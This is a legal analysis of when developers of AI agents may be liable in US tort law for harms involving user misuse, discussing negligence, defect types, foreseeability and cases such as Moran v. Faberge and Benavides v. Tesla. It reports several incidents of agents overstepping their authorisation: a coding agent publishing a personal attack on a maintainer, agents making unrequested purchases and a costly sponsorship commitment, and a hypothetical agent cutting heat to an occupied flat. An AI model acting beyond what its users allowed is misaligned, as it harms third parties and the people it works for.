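# Failure to Warn and Foreseeable Misuse: When AI Agent Developers Could Be Liable for What Users Do

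## What must an injured person prove against the developer of an AI agent?

Tort law lets an injured person recover money from whoever wrongfully caused the injury. In the United States it is mostly state law and mostly common law, which judges develop case by case. A person harmed by an AI agent can bring two main kinds of claim against the company that built it. A negligence claim requires proof that the company failed to take reasonable care, and a products liability claim requires proof that it sold something defective. Both are harder to win when a user did something with the agent that the developer had advised against, because the developer can argue that the user was at fault.

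### The agent and the people around it

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a browser or a payment account, to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The *AI Liability Report* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, similarly defines agents as systems that can achieve complex goals "with limited direct supervision or instruction". *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) emphasizes autonomy, meaning only that the developer has not fully settled in advance what the system will do.

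*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) illustrates how an agent differs from a chatbot in practice. When a user asks a chatbot to draft an email, it produces text and the user decides whether to send it. But an agent told to "book the cheapest flight for my conference next week" may search several airlines, compare prices, enter the payment details and buy the ticket without anyone checking the steps in between.

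The developer is the company that builds the agent and puts it on the market. Often one company trains the underlying model and another builds the agent on top of it. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) distinguishes the two, while Herbosch treats them as a single developer, which is simpler and is enough for most purposes. The deployer is the business or person that sets the agent up, connects it to other systems and puts it to work. The user gives the agent instructions and is often an employee or customer of the deployer. A third party is someone who was hurt but neither bought nor used the agent.

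### Misuse, malfunction and the cases in between

In a pure case of misuse, the agent works as it should and a person uses it to do harm. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a crypto wallet and empty it. In a pure malfunction, the person behaves sensibly and the agent goes wrong. Ramakrishnan cites an incident in which OpenAI's Operator agent charged $31 of eggs to its user's credit card without being told to.

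Many incidents are neither clearly malfunction nor clearly misuse. Yao describes a software maintainer's report, from February 2026, that a coding agent had written and published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The agent's operator had reportedly given it wide freedom to find bugs, submit fixes and blog, with minimal prompts, and had not read the post before it went up. The operator was careless but never asked for an attack on anyone. Yao suggests classifying each stage of such an incident instead of the whole, and using the interaction log to find the point at which the agent went beyond what its user had authorised. That seems right, and it matters for the lawsuit because a malfunction claim concerns the agent's own behaviour, while a misuse claim concerns what the developer should have expected of other people. In a mixed case, each side will therefore argue for the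 description that helps it.

Some cases involve both misuse by the user and a harmful action the user did not request. Suppose a property company buys an agent advertised as able to run any operation, and connects it to the controls of its buildings. The agent has a confirmation step, in which a person approves each action before the agent takes it, and the instructions say to leave that step on. A manager switches it off and tells the agent to cut energy costs. The agent shuts off the heating in an occupied flat, and the tenant ends up in hospital. The company is the deployer, the manager is the user and the tenant is the third party. Turning off the confirmation step was misuse, but the agent shut off the heating without being asked to.

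### Whose law applies

What the tenant must prove depends partly on the state, but lawyers tend to start from the Restatements, which are summaries of the common law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and professors. A Restatement binds a court only if that court adopts it. According to the American Law Institute (2025), a Restatement gives the law "as it presently stands or might appropriately be stated by a court". The second half of that phrase gives the drafters considerable room to go beyond existing law. The ALI Adviser describes a tension between recapitulating the law and reformulating it, "subtly transforming it in the process".

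The main text on defective products is the products liability volume of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*. It replaced section 402A of the second Restatement, though not in every state. *Purdy v. Deere & Co* (2021), an Oregon Court of Appeals decision, explains that Oregon's legislature wrote the comments to section 402A into its statute as the guide to interpretation. The American Law Institute reports that Utah's Supreme Court relied on both Restatements when it widened one of its rules on warnings. So the tenant's lawyer would look up the state's own cases first.

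### Negligence

An injured person who sues for negligence must prove duty, breach, causation and harm. Ramakrishnan regards negligence as the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law.

Duty is usually easy to establish when someone has suffered bodily injury. Under the Restatement, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm has a general duty of reasonable care, though courts make exceptions for policy reasons. According to Herbosch, this duty requires software developers to develop reliable software and to give users adequate instructions for using it reliably.

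Breach means falling short of what a reasonable developer would have done. Courts and scholars often assess this with the Learned Hand test, named after the judge who formulated it in 1947. Under this test, omitting a precaution is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* is the size of that harm. If a precaution only lowers the risk, its cost is compared with the reduction in expected harm. Some figures that Ramakrishnan uses for a different point, about insolvency, can illustrate this. A developer faces a possible catastrophe that would cost $200 billion. A basic safety regime costs $10 million and leaves a 1% chance of catastrophe, an advanced one costs $50 million and leaves 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and leaves 0.1%. Going from basic to advanced costs another $40 million and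 removes $1 billion of expected harm (0.5% of $200 billion). Going from advanced to comprehensive costs another $150 million and removes $800 million. On these numbers, a developer that stopped at the basic or advanced regime would have difficulty showing that it took reasonable care.

Real cases rarely come with such numbers. Herbosch points out that there is often no single measure of an AI system's quality, since a change that reduces one kind of error may increase another, and that further training eventually stops being worth its cost. A developer is not negligent merely because its agent does worse than a competitor's. The injured person also knows far less than the developer about what happened in testing. To ease that burden, Ramakrishnan proposes letting a plaintiff who shows that an AI model clearly malfunctioned go to the jury without further evidence of carelessness. Products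 liability already has a similar doctrine, and negligence has an older one, *res ipsa loquitur* (roughly, the accident speaks for itself), but applying this approach to AI models would be an extension of existing law.

The injured person must prove that the breach made a difference to what happened and that the harm is of a kind for which the law holds a defendant responsible, which depends mostly on foreseeability. For negligent failure to warn, the Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction, *CACI No. 1222. Negligence*, requires that the failure was "a substantial factor" in causing the harm. Even a carefully built AI system makes mistakes, so it may be unclear whether better work would have prevented a particular one. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) suggests borrowing from medical malpractice law, where a patient can recover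 for the loss of a chance. Damages would equal the whole harm multiplied by the probability that the wrong caused it. If proper testing had a 40% chance of preventing an injury worth $100,000, the developer would owe $40,000.

### Products liability and its three defects

Under section 1 of the products Restatement, a business that sells or distributes a defective product is liable for the harm the defect causes to persons or property. On its face, this rule does not require the plaintiff to show that anyone was careless. According to Herbosch, the plaintiff must instead show that the agent is a product, that the developer sold it, and that a defect in the unaltered agent caused the damage. The defect must be one of three kinds.

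A product has a manufacturing defect when it "departs from its intended design even though all possible care was exercised", as quoted in an outline from NYU Law (2014). The standard example is the one bottle in a million with a crack in it. Liability is strict, so the plaintiff does not have to prove carelessness. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1201. Strict Liability* (2025), the plaintiff must prove that the defendant made or sold the product, that it had the defect when it left the defendant's possession, that the plaintiff was harmed, and that the defect was a substantial factor in the harm. Unfortunately for plaintiffs, this category fits AI badly, because bad outputs mostly come from training, which courts would probably treat as part of the design. Herbosch wants to change the law so that poor training data is treated as the equivalent of a manufacturing flaw,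 which would bring a large share of agent failures under strict liability.

Under the Restatement, a product has a design defect when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks and its omission leaves the product not reasonably safe. The alternative-design requirement was controversial when the Restatement appeared, and not every state has it. Steenson (1998) explains in *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)* that plaintiffs in Minnesota need not prove a feasible alternative. California lets some plaintiffs rely on what consumers expect. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), the product must have been less safe than an ordinary consumer would have expected "when used or misused in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way". Because this test includes foreseeable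 misuse, a departure from the instructions does not by itself defeat a design claim.

The third kind is the warning defect, and section 2(c) of the Restatement supplies the test. It has three parts:

- The product posed foreseeable risks of harm.
- Reasonable instructions or warnings, from the seller or someone earlier in the chain of distribution, could have reduced or avoided those risks.
- Leaving them out makes the product "not reasonably safe".

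A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, calls the definition of a warning defect less clear than that of a design defect and reports that it has "bedeviled courts and commentators alike". The reviewer favours a proposal by James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, the two scholars who drafted the products Restatement, to make plaintiffs propose a reasonable alternative warning, as they already must propose an alternative design. Under that proposal, the tenant would have to supply the sentence that the manual should have contained.

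The word "strict" is misleading for the second and third kinds. Ramakrishnan observes that asking whether a safer design or a better warning was reasonable comes very close to asking whether the developer took reasonable care. Under California's instruction on strict liability for failure to warn, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025), a developer can be liable only for risks that were known, or knowable from generally accepted scientific knowledge, when the product was sold.

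### Is an agent a product at all?

Products liability applies only to products, which have traditionally been understood as tangible things. Writing on Law.com, McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) say the prevailing theory is that software is not a product. However, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida treated a chatbot app as a product for claims about its design. Ramakrishnan calls the question unsettled. A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that the Lyft app is a product. In 2023, a federal judge in California treated certain design features of social media platforms as products. That same year, a California state judge held that the platforms were not products but let the negligence claims against them go ahead.

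An agent is arguably a service. Herbosch notes that courts have sometimes treated software that supplies information as a service because it does the work of a human professional. And a developer that runs the agent on its own computers and charges for the results may not have sold anything. Gabison and Xian argue that agents become more like services as they become more autonomous, so negligence may suit them better, perhaps with the deployer liable for the agent much as an employer is for an employee. Oddly, this would make it easier for developers to escape strict liability as their agents do more without supervision.

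Herbosch nevertheless expects courts to classify agents as products. He relies on commentary in the Restatement that gives two reasons for holding manufacturers liable: it is fair to put the loss on the manufacturer who created the risk and took the profit, and an injured person has difficulty tracing a defect back up the supply chain. An article in Lawfare reaches the same conclusion because AI can do harm on a large scale. The European Union has revised its product liability directive to expressly cover software. The Restatement's reasons seem to fit an agent sold in identical form to thousands of businesses, but they fit an agent built to order for one client much less well.

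Whether products liability applies makes only a limited difference to a claim about warnings, because a plaintiff can also sue for failure to warn in negligence. A plaintiff who can't use products liability loses the consumer-expectations test, any claim for a manufacturing defect, and the chance to sue other sellers in the chain without proving fault. But negligence also covers conduct that products liability does not, such as that of a developer that hasn't sold or distributed anything. Ramakrishnan's examples include a developer that guards a dangerous model so poorly that someone steals it, and one that uses an agent only inside its own business.

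### When the loss is only money

The second obstacle, which may well be the bigger one for agents, is the economic loss rule. Courts developed this limit as products liability expanded in the 1960s (Farnsworth 2016, *The Economic Loss Rule*). The core of the rule is that a manufacturer is strictly liable for physical harm, but not for the pure economic loss caused by a defect that damaged only the product itself (Geistfeld 2016, *The Contractually Based Economic Loss Rule in Tort Law*). The buyer normally has to seek compensation for that loss under the contract.

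The economic loss rule can bar a tort claim even when machinery is badly damaged. In 2020 a federal appeals court applying Texas law rejected an insurer's claim for nearly $8 million against a company that had installed faulty control software at an electric utility. Sams (2020) reports in *Economic Loss Rule Bars Insurer Recovery for Utility's Damaged Turbine* that the software had led to extensive damage to generating equipment. The court said that a buyer cannot recover from a seller in tort "for damage to the product itself". If the agent in the heating case had wrecked the boiler instead of exposing the tenant to cold, the property company's claim might have failed for the same reason, depending on what a court took "the product" to include.

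Negligence law offers little help to someone who has lost only money. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (New York, 1931), accountants carelessly prepared an audit report, and a lender lost money by relying on it. The lender could not recover for the accountants' negligence because it had no special relationship with them. Ramakrishnan applies the same reasoning to a developer that negligently fails to test an agent, which then defrauds a consumer. Under orthodox doctrine, the developer owes the consumer no duty, so the consumer has no negligence claim. He thinks this result is wrong and proposes that courts recognise a narrow duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be intentional torts or crimes if a person did them. This duty would cover a "fraud bot", but would not clearly cover an agent that merely wastes money when someone uses it carelessly.

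Agents often spend money. The *New York Times* reported in March 2026, and Yao retells, that a man named Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. His loss was purely financial, so a tort claim against the developer would probably fail under the economic loss rule. Heyneman would be left with whatever his contract with the developer gave him, which in consumer software may be very little.

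The rule does not bar the tenant from recovering hospital bills and lost wages, because these financial losses result from a bodily injury.

### The tenant against the developer

In negligence, the tenant would allege that the developer sold an agent for "any operation" without finding out what it does when told to save energy in an occupied building, and that it let a single manager remove the one check that would have caught the mistake. For the design claim, the tenant would point to alternatives that sound cheap to build: a minimum temperature that the agent cannot go below, or a confirmation step that stays on for heating regardless of the settings. On warnings, the tenant would say that the developer told users to leave the confirmation step on but didn't tell them that without it the agent may cut off heat to an occupied flat. A manufacturing claim is probably not worth making, since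 any other copy of the agent would presumably have done much the same thing.

The developer would first deny that it sold a product, but the negligence claim would survive even if that argument succeeded. Its stronger defenses concern the manager. The agent as delivered would have asked before changing the heating, and it stopped asking because the manager disregarded an express instruction. The developer would call this an alteration of the product, a misuse it had no reason to expect, or a superseding cause, meaning a later act by someone else that relieves the first wrongdoer of liability. It would add that a longer warning would not have helped, since the manager ignored the short one. It would also argue that the property company should pay all or at least most of the damages, because the company knows about heating, knew that the flat was occupied, and had its own obligations to the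 tenant.

The tenant can answer most of these arguments. The developer built the switch that the manager used, so it is strange to call flipping it an alteration, and a company that advertises an agent for any operation will struggle to argue that it did not foresee someone using the agent on a boiler. Herbosch argues that someone who had no say in the use of an agent should have a claim against both the developer and the deployer, here the property company, and that the deployer's share should grow with how well it understood the agent's limits. On that view, the developer's manual is evidence for both sides. The more the developer told the property company about what could happen with the confirmation step off, the more of the damages it can shift to the company.

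## When does a user's misuse count as foreseeable?

The manager in the heating case misused the agent, and that will be the developer's main defence. But American courts excuse a manufacturer only from misuse it had no good reason to expect. The products Restatement covers this in comments m and p, two passages of commentary on its definition of a defect.

Under comment m, a seller is responsible only for uses that it could reasonably foresee, and does not have to guard against every conceivable use or abuse of its product. So a plaintiff must show more than that someone could have imagined the misuse. Whether the use was foreseeable and whether the risk was foreseeable are also separate questions under comment m. With ordinary machinery, experts can usually work out the dangers once they know how people will use it, while a drug or a toxic chemical may have dangers that nobody knows about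 yet. Agents seem closer to drugs, because a developer may know that users skip approval prompts and still not know what its agent will do when that happens.

Under comment p, misuse can bear on whether the product was defective, what caused the harm and how the parties share the damages. Some misuse is so unreasonable, unusual and costly to prevent that the seller has no duty to design or warn against it.

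All of these could come up in the heating case. The developer would first argue that it had no duty to plan for a manager who ignores an express instruction. If the court thinks some managers will predictably ignore it, their behaviour becomes part of the test for a defect, and the jury must compare the agent with a safer design, assuming that some users will switch off the confirmation step. On causation, the developer might show that the manager would have turned off the heating by hand anyway, or argue that the manager's decision was a superseding cause. The victim's share of the fault matters least, because the tenant did nothing wrong. If the manager had been the victim, a jury in most states could have reduced the damages in proportion to the manager's fault.

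States differ on what each side must prove. Under Maryland law, according to LexPlug's summary of *Ellsworth v. Sherne Lingerie, Inc*, misuse matters only because it can defeat the plaintiff's proof of a defect or causation, and it is not a separate defence. Careless use does not count as misuse if the manufacturer could reasonably have foreseen it.

### The cologne and the candle

How specifically a court describes the risk can decide the case. One evening in June 1969, two teenage girls in a Maryland basement agreed that a candle wasn't scented, so 15-year-old Randy Williams poured some of Fabergé's Tigress cologne onto it, below the flame. The cologne flared up and burned 17-year-old Nancy Moran on the neck and chest. The cologne was about 82% alcohol, and its vapour could ignite at 73°F, roughly the temperature that night. The bottle carried no warning.

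A jury awarded Moran $27,000 and her father about $2,700, but the trial judge set the verdict aside. On appeal, in *Moran v. Williams* (1974), the Maryland Court of Special Appeals asked whether Fabergé should have foreseen "that two teenage girls would attempt to scent a burning candle" with its cologne. Described that specifically, the misuse seems hard to foresee, and Fabergé won the appeal.

In *Moran v. Faberge* (1975), Maryland's highest court reinstated the verdict, asking whether the harm fell within "a general field of danger which should have been anticipated". Fabergé only needed to foresee that cologne in a home might come close to a flame, for example if a woman lit a cigarette at her dressing table or knocked the bottle onto a candle. It did not need to foresee the girls' experiment. Two Fabergé officials had testified that the company knew about the danger. The jury could consider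 the cologne's 27 years without an accident, but that record did not settle the matter. The court added that a warning costs little more than extra print on a label.

The court quoted the torts scholar William Prosser's observation that almost every event is foreseeable to some degree, but none is entirely foreseeable because nobody can predict its exact details. In the heating case, foreseeability therefore depends on how the risk is described. Every developer foresees that an agent might harm someone through careless use, but none foresees that a manager at a property company will disable the confirmation step, ask for lower energy bills, and thereby cause the agent to cut the heat in one occupied flat and put the tenant in hospital. Neither description is much use as a test, since each gives the same answer in every case.

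The Maryland court's test lies between these extremes. A manufacturer must warn of a hidden danger that it knows or should know about, if the danger could cause injury when the product comes into contact with things normally present where people use it. An agent sold for any operation will end up connected to occupied buildings. The hidden danger is that the agent may pursue a target at the expense of people nobody mentioned. Under this test, a jury could find it foreseeable that a user would switch off the approval step and that the agent would then change a building's controls in a way that hurt an occupant.

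One way to decide how specifically to describe a misuse is to ask what a precaution would have had to guard against. A minimum temperature would have protected the tenant whether the manager wanted to save money, was running a test or clicked the wrong button, so the manager's reasons should not matter. "Careless use" is too broad, because no particular precaution deals with it. None of these courts state the rule this way, but it fits the Maryland court's practice of comparing the danger with the cost of a warning.

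Other courts have been less generous to victims, and not very consistent. The Maryland Court of Appeals listed decisions that let a jury find it foreseeable that a baby would drink furniture polish, and others holding that no manufacturer could foresee a housewife splashing cleaning fluid into her eye. Courts had also disagreed about whether a car manufacturer should foresee collisions. Judge O'Donnell, who dissented in Moran's case, accepted the general principles but thought the precedents rested on better evidence. The polish manufacturer, for instance, knew of 32 earlier cases in which young children had swallowed its product, ten of them fatal.

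Maryland's approach also has a limit when users ignore specific warnings. In *Lightolier v. Hoon*, someone had packed thermal insulation too close to a light fixture, despite specific fire warnings on the fixture and in its manual. The Maryland Court of Appeals treated the failure to follow those warnings as misuse and as a proximate cause of the fire. Fabergé had given no warning. The developer in the heating case falls between the two, because it told users to leave the confirmation step on but didn't tell them what might happen if they turned it off.

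### A fast car on slower tyres

The property company could add that the developer invited misuse by advertising its agent for "any operation". It seems plausible that broad marketing widens the range of misuse a seller must expect, and lawyers can cite *LeBouef v. Goodyear Tire & Rubber Company* (1980) in support. In that case, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied Louisiana law.

In January 1976 Shelby Leleux bought a Mercury Cougar with a 425-horsepower engine. The car could exceed 100 miles per hour, but Goodyear had designed and tested its tyres for a maximum of about 85. Ford, which made the car, knew this. It told owners in the manual that continuous driving above 90 required high-speed tyres, but not whether their car had them. That June, after a night of drinking, Leleux drove at 100 or more for about six minutes. The tread came off a rear tyre and the car crashed, killing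 Leleux and badly injuring his passenger.

Ford argued that driving so fast was misuse. Louisiana law at the time protected "normal use" of a product, which included every reasonably foreseeable use, and the court held that Ford should have readily expected some owners to drive faster than 85 miles per hour. It cited the car's "intended and recognized appeal to youthful drivers" and said that its allure lay largely in its power and speed.

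The case only modestly supports the argument about marketing. The court cited no advertisements. It reasonably assumed that Ford had "no doubt exploited" the car's speed in selling it. It also said in a footnote that it would be "blinking reality" to suppose that Ford could not expect buyers of any car to speed now and then. Ford would probably have lost even if its advertising had been dull, because the car's engine mattered more than the advertising.

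The case does support the claim that a seller who promotes a capability will have difficulty calling its use abnormal. That helps the tenant's argument about the boiler, but it does much less to show that the developer should have expected the manager to switch off the confirmation step. An advertisement promising that the agent runs a building after everyone has gone home would help the tenant show this, because the manager would then only have been trying to get what the developer had promised.

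Ford also argued that it had no duty to warn because the danger of speeding is obvious. The court replied that the general hazards of speed were obvious but the risk of tread separation was not. It therefore described the misuse broadly and the danger narrowly, and both choices helped the victims. In an earlier case, *Schemel v. General Motors Corporation*, a federal appeals court described the danger broadly and ruled for the manufacturer. It held that the dangers of unlawful speed are "neither latent nor concealed" and that a manufacturer need not guard against "grossly careless misuse" by reckless drivers. The same dispute will come up with agents. Most people know that AI makes mistakes, but far fewer know that an agent told to save energy might turn off the heating while someone is at home.

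Ford was liable even though Goodyear's tyre was not defective in itself, because Ford had put it on a car that could go faster than the tyre could safely handle and had not given an adequate warning. A company that builds an agent on someone else's model is in much the same position, and it can't avoid liability by showing that the model was fine for other purposes.

Louisiana has since narrowed its rule. Its legislature replaced "normal use" with "reasonably anticipated use", and the Fifth Circuit has explained that manufacturers are no longer responsible for every conceivable foreseeable use. One state court accepted that a person might stand on the back part of a folding chair but did not hold the manufacturer responsible. In another case under the newer statute, however, the Fifth Circuit said that a manufacturer "must anticipate foreseeable misuse" when it decides what to warn about.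 A lawyer who relies on the Mercury case therefore needs to check how much of it the relevant state still follows.

### The Autopilot verdict

A more recent case, *Benavides v. Tesla*, has much more in common with AI agents. It involved a partly automated product, a careless user, a manual that advised against what the user did, and two victims who were bystanders. The facts below come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), which sets out what the parties agreed on before trial.

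On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S toward a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot combined cruise control that adapts to traffic with steering that keeps the car in its lane. On that kind of road it limited the car to 45 miles per hour, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it gave no audible alert and did not brake. It went through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

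McGee told the police that he had looked down for his phone and run the stop sign, and he later testified that watching the road was his job even with Autopilot on. In the three months he had owned the car, Autopilot had given him 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. After a strikeout he would often pull over, put the car into park and back into drive, and continue using Autopilot. He had already had one strikeout on the day of the crash and was one chime away from another. Tesla had recorded all this but had not significantly restricted his use of Autopilot.

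In its owner's manual, Tesla told drivers to use the automatic steering "only on highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver". But the car allowed Autopilot on the two-lane county road that McGee took. Tesla's marketing was less cautious than its manual. Before McGee bought the car, the company ran a commercial stating that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons". In 2017 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that in about two years owners would be able to sleep in their moving cars.

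There was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial or heard Musk's claims, and he did not think Musk had influenced his purchase. He had probably watched videos from Tesla or elsewhere online, including one of people driving with their hands off the wheel. He knew the car was not self-driving, but he believed that on Autopilot it would stop for a parked car.

The victims' side brought four claims: defective design, failure to warn, defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation. The design and warning claims went to the jury, after the judge had disposed of the other two. On design, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), they proposed three alternatives:

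- geofencing, meaning software that would have stopped Autopilot from working on that road
- a camera to check that the driver was watching the road
- automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane

On warnings, they argued that Tesla had not done enough to make the limits of Autopilot clear.

On August 1, 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025). It also imposed $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim, on Tesla alone. Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* puts the whole verdict at $329 million, which leaves about $129 million in compensatory damages. Tesla's 33% share of that was about $42.6 million, which Insurance Journal (2026) breaks down into $19.5 million for the Benavides side and $23.1 million for Angulo. In total, Tesla owed about $243 million.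 McGee had already settled. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026).

Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash, that it had no duty to warn and had given extensive warnings anyway, and that Musk's statements had prejudiced the jury. It also argued that Florida law capped punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages it owed, or about $128 million. Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict.

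Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, and several business groups filed briefs supporting it in July 2026. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) summarises a brief arguing that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. Electrek reports that Florida's attorney general has also filed in the case. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), listed the appeal as pending when it was last updated on July 9.

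The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash and that ordinary buyers did not expect the three features. It adds that braking for things outside the lane can make a car stop for hazards that aren't there and get hit from behind. It also says that requiring a warning that distracted driving is dangerous is nonsensical. Its claim that McGee "overrode every safety feature" is overstated, because the parties agreed that Autopilot was still engaged to some degree and disputed whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the brakes.

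The Chamber's arguments are stronger against the braking proposal than against geofencing. Tesla itself had decided where drivers should not use the steering feature, and its car could evidently distinguish highways from other roads, since it applied a lower speed limit off the highway. Causation is the harder problem for the plaintiffs. Their own experts conceded that blocking Autopilot on that road would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have reached for his phone in any car. The plaintiffs answered that Autopilot had made him complacent, which is plausible but hard to prove for an individual driver.

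### What carries over to software agents

The verdict does not bind other courts, and the jury gave percentages but no reasons. Still, parts of the case apply well to agents. Autopilot and a typical agent both do most of a job and rely on a person to catch the rest, which people are bad at. Both may also permit something that their instructions forbid. Tesla told drivers not to use Autopilot on county roads but let them do it, just as the developer in the heating case told users to leave the confirmation step on but let them switch it off. A developer that runs the agent on its own servers may also be able to see which customers have turned off approvals, much as Tesla could count McGee's strikeouts. He had 23, which makes it hard to call another one unexpected.

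Some differences between cars and agents help the agent's developer. A car does one thing, in surroundings that engineers have studied for a century, and the harm a collision can cause is well known. A general-purpose agent might be reading email in one office and adjusting boilers in another, and its developer can't test it in every setting. A car is also plainly a product, and crashes injure people, so Tesla could not argue that it provided a service or that the loss was only economic, as an agent's developer can. An agent usually also has a deployer, which decides what the agent can access.

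Other differences help the victim. McGee was supposed to watch the road, so his failure to do so was clearly misuse. People who give an agent a task are often paying so that they don't have to watch it, which makes inattention close to ordinary use. McGee also had his foot on the accelerator, whereas the manager never touched the heating. Because the agent chose that step itself, it is harder to call the manager the sole cause.

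Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* says the question of how far companies must go to make their products foolproof is an old one. It suggests that juries may be readier to blame the designers when a company markets its system as the start of an autonomous future. The Tesla verdict is consistent with that, but nobody can tell how much the marketing contributed to the jury assigning Tesla 33% of the fault, because the jury gave no reasons.

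### Unpredictability as a design choice

A developer may accept that it should have foreseen the misuse but deny that it could have foreseen what the agent did next. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) argues that developers should not benefit from this defence, because they created the unpredictability.

Abungu's argument starts from how engineers work. They define a component by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them, and leave everything else out. The designer of a coffee machine, for example, does not ask where the water and beans come from. Abungu calls such decisions "abstraction choices". A developer that builds on a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, gets more accuracy than with a simple decision tree, but can no longer explain the results. A developer that uses reinforcement learning specifies a reward and lets the system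 find its own way to obtain it. In both cases, he says, the developer has traded predictability for performance.

Abungu considers three replies. The first is that opacity is inherent in such systems. He answers that developers could draw their abstractions more carefully, and that ignoring known risks is a choice. The second is that companies spend heavily on making their models interpretable, but he regards this as a reaction to a problem they created and as secondary to performance. The third is that the whole industry builds AI this way. He points out that courts have often found an industry's customs careless.

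The last of these answers is the strongest. The first is weaker because nobody can build a capable agent out of decision trees, so the real choice was whether to sell agents at all. Choosing to sell them may still be a good reason to make developers pay, but that is the usual argument for strict liability and has little to do with what anyone could foresee. It also suits malfunctions better than misuse, because the choice of a transformer helps explain why the agent turned off the heating but not why the manager turned off the confirmation step.

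His proposal depends on how a negligence case is divided between judge and jury. The judge decides whether the defendant owed a duty. The jury normally decides whether the defendant breached it and whether the harm was closely enough connected to the breach, which lawyers call proximate cause. Foreseeability can come up at each stage. If the judge finds the harm unforeseeable at the duty stage, the case ends before a jury hears it.

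Abungu would keep existing rules where they already favour plaintiffs, as in Oregon, where courts in effect presume that harm was foreseeable when they decide on duty. Elsewhere, he would replace detailed inquiries into duty with a broad category. In states such as New York, where judges now look closely at the particular facts, judges would treat as foreseeable any personal injury that results from the "misuse, misalignment, or malfunction" of a developer's agent, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what people intended. In states such as Iowa and Nebraska, which presume a duty but let judges set it aside for policy reasons, judges could do so only in extraordinary circumstances, such as a threat to national security. Juries would consider the detailed facts when deciding breach and proximate cause. The proposal covers only personal injury caused by agents that can carry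 out several steps by themselves.

In the heating case, a judge in a state like New York might currently ask whether the developer could have foreseen this particular shutdown, and might dismiss the claim if not. Under Abungu's proposal, the tenant's claim would reach a jury because the agent injured a person through misuse, misalignment, or both.

One objection is that foreseeability would then limit nothing, because "misuse, misalignment, or malfunction" covers nearly every way an agent could hurt somebody. Abungu discusses a related criticism by the legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, who argue that requiring people to prevent harms they could not foresee is unfair and will not make anyone more careful. He replies that foreseeability would still matter, only later in the case, and that easier access to the courts has some value even if it does not lead to more precautions.

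Whether that reply succeeds depends on how juries describe the risk. If they ask about a general field of danger, as in Moran's case, foreseeability will also exclude little under proximate cause. Liability would then depend mainly on whether the developer took reasonable care. That seems acceptable where someone has been physically hurt, since a careful developer can still win. But it would have to win at trial, and many defendants settle to avoid one. Abungu says his reform would not discourage innovation much, because it concerns a small subset of AI applications. But his examples are agents that schedule surgery and control kitchen stoves, and the subset will not stay small if many people use agents like these.

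Mukherjee and Chang (2026) would rely on foreseeability even less. In *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, they argue that human and machine contributions are now too entangled to separate, so they would replace inquiries into causation with strict or no-fault schemes for particular sectors or whole enterprises. This would spare the tenant a long argument about the manager, but it would probably need legislation, whereas judges could adopt most of Abungu's proposal without it.

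### Developers' own words as evidence

Under the current rules, plaintiffs still need evidence of what a developer expected, and AI companies publish a great deal of it. Their usage policies list prohibited uses, and their misuse reports describe how customers have violated those policies. Their system cards, which report a model's tests and risks at release, may record the behaviour that later causes harm. Some of their executives also warn the public about AI in general.

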